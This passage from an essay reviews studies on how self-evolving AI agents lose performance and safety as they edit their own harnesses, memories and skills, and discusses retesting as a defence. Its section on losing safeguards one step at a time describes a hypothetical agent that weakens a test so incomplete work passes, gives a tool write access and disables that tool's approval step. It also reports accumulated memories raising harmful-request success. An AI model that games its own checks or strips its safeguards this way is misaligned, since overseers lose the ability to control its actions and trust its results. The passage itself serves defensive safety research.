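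The damage was larger on GAIA, where the score of a single harness for GPT-5.4 fell from 73.8% in round 4 to 49.5% by round 15. Keeping separate versions of the harness for different groups of tasks prevented the decline, because an edit for one group couldn't disrupt another, and the score reached 87.4%. But the system chose each task's version using earlier results on the same tasks. A new task would get the version with the best overall score, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new tasks.

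### Harmless memories that make an agent less careful

Accumulated items can make an agent less safe even when no two of them conflict. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memories of harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 51% with GPT-4o as a web agent, and it also rose for the other six models tested.

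The memories mostly described how to get things done, which seems to have made the agents more likely to act and less likely to refuse. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38%, so longer prompts alone don't explain the change. Retrieving more memories at once made the agent less safe. No memory was dangerous by itself, so an admission test for dangerous memories would have let them all in.

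Zhao and colleagues repeated the safety test every 20 steps in a simulated household. The agents became less safe early on, and none returned to its original level. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem, but they also made the agents refuse some harmless ones.

A decline can be hard to repair even after it is detected. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write skills for itself and keep them all. On 50 terminal tasks, its success rate rose from 48% with 35 skills to 62% with 105, then fell to 50% with 179. Removing eight skills the researchers had identified as harmful raised the rate only to 52%. The agent had written later skills with the harmful ones in its context, so it may have copied their mistakes. Removing the later skills written this way as well recovered just over half of the loss.

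Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which is too strong. A developer who had saved the collection of 105 skills could restore it, but would lose any useful skills written since. Preventing the problem worked better. When the researchers tested skills individually and then together before admitting them, the agent reached 72% with 37 skills, compared with 64% without the joint test.

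The rise and fall is less certain than it looks because the 95% intervals are about 30 points wide. The agent also learned its skills from the same 50 tasks. On a separate set of simpler command-line problems, the full collection of 179 skills still beat three hand-written ones, 65.5% to 57.5%, so a collection that hurts on long tasks may help on short ones.

### Losing safeguards one step at a time

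Performance tests are especially poor at detecting a gradual loss of safeguards. Gertler and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that makes three changes to its own harness. It edits a test so that incomplete work passes, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. They call this pattern "progressive envelope degradation". The envelope is the set of limits the harness places on the agent.

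Each change could pass an admission test based on task scores. Weakening the test of the agent's work raises scores or leaves them unchanged, write access lets the agent finish more tasks, and removing the approval step saves time. Each change looks small compared with the version just before it, so reviewing them one at a time doesn't reveal how much control the user has lost. After all three, the agent can write files without permission and nobody reliably checks its work.

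Shah and Kathrotia's rule that a revision should never have more access than its predecessor would stop the last two changes. The edited test needs separate protection, and *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of why. It gave each of an agent's skills its own set of tests and let the agent repair edits that failed. Of the accepted versions, 9% damaged performance on older tasks when the tests stayed fixed during a repair, compared with 24% when the system rewrote the tests to suit the proposed edit.

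An overseer can look for the whole pattern by comparing the current permissions, approvals and tests with those of both the previous version and an approved starting version. The protected log that Gertler and colleagues propose would help if it records each change where it takes effect. Gaps in its sequence of records would be a warning. The system should declare any part it can't observe, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a missing record for evidence that nothing changed.

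### What retesting the whole harness can catch

Testing the whole harness regularly would catch many of these problems. It would have shown the telecom agent's decline by round 6, and it did show the loss of safety in Zhao and colleagues' household test. Zhang and colleagues also tried SHE, a method that retests the whole harness after an update, and it reduced their 43 pairwise failures to 12.

Those 12 show the main weakness of retesting, which is that a dangerous combination stays hidden until a task activates it. If a combination matters in one request out of 1,000, a test of 200 random requests has only an 18% chance of including such a request. The Self-Healing Harness also replays its saved sessions with all accepted rules in force, but Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that this detects only problems that those sessions trigger. Yi and colleagues found that a joint check caught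 52% of conflicts between skills when five skills changed at once, down from 71%.

In Yi and colleagues' experiments, tests written at the start and never updated covered 71% of older tasks, while tests rewritten every 50 rounds covered 86%. With the rewritten tests, the agent also lost less of its earlier performance (7.3 points instead of 10.6). But the rewritten tests no longer protected 22% of the behaviours the original tests had covered. Carrying the most important tests forward reduced this to 9%, which supports keeping a permanent core of safety tests and adding new ones as the work changes.

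Accepted changes can still harm covered tasks. An accepted change harmed a given covered task 4% of the time, compared with 18% for an uncovered one. Because most tasks were covered, covered tasks accounted for 58% of the lost performance.

The average score on a retest can hide the tasks an edit broke, because the tasks it fixed offset them. *VERSE* (2026), which lets an optimiser try out harness edits before submitting them, reports that the submitted edits in 18 runs fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134. To expose such losses, *SAGE* (2026) compares the old and new versions on each item, gives extra weight to items that break, and accepts an edit only if its gains are statistically reliable.

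Comparing results on individual tasks requires repeated runs, because results vary even when the harness is unchanged. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) compared changes after an edit with changes between runs of the same version. In late rounds, variation between runs accounted for about a third of the apparent changes in one memory system and two thirds in another. One experiment ran each version three times and counted a question as repaired only if the agent failed it in all three runs before an edit and passed it in all three after. By this measure, each late-round edit repaired 0.16% of questions, while comparing two groups of runs of an unchanged version gave 0.15%.

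Retesting also can't prevent harm that happens before the next test. Testing more often reduces that harm but requires more work, and it doesn't help with irreversible actions. These are also hard to test in advance. Yi and colleagues' tests, which reset the environment before each run, were much worse at identifying harmful edits when the edits involved irreversible actions. Their F1 score, which combines missed problems and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect test, was 0.61, against 0.90 in the main audit. The harness therefore still needs to require approval or run a check before each payment, deletion or message to an outsider, and the agent must not be able to switch this off.
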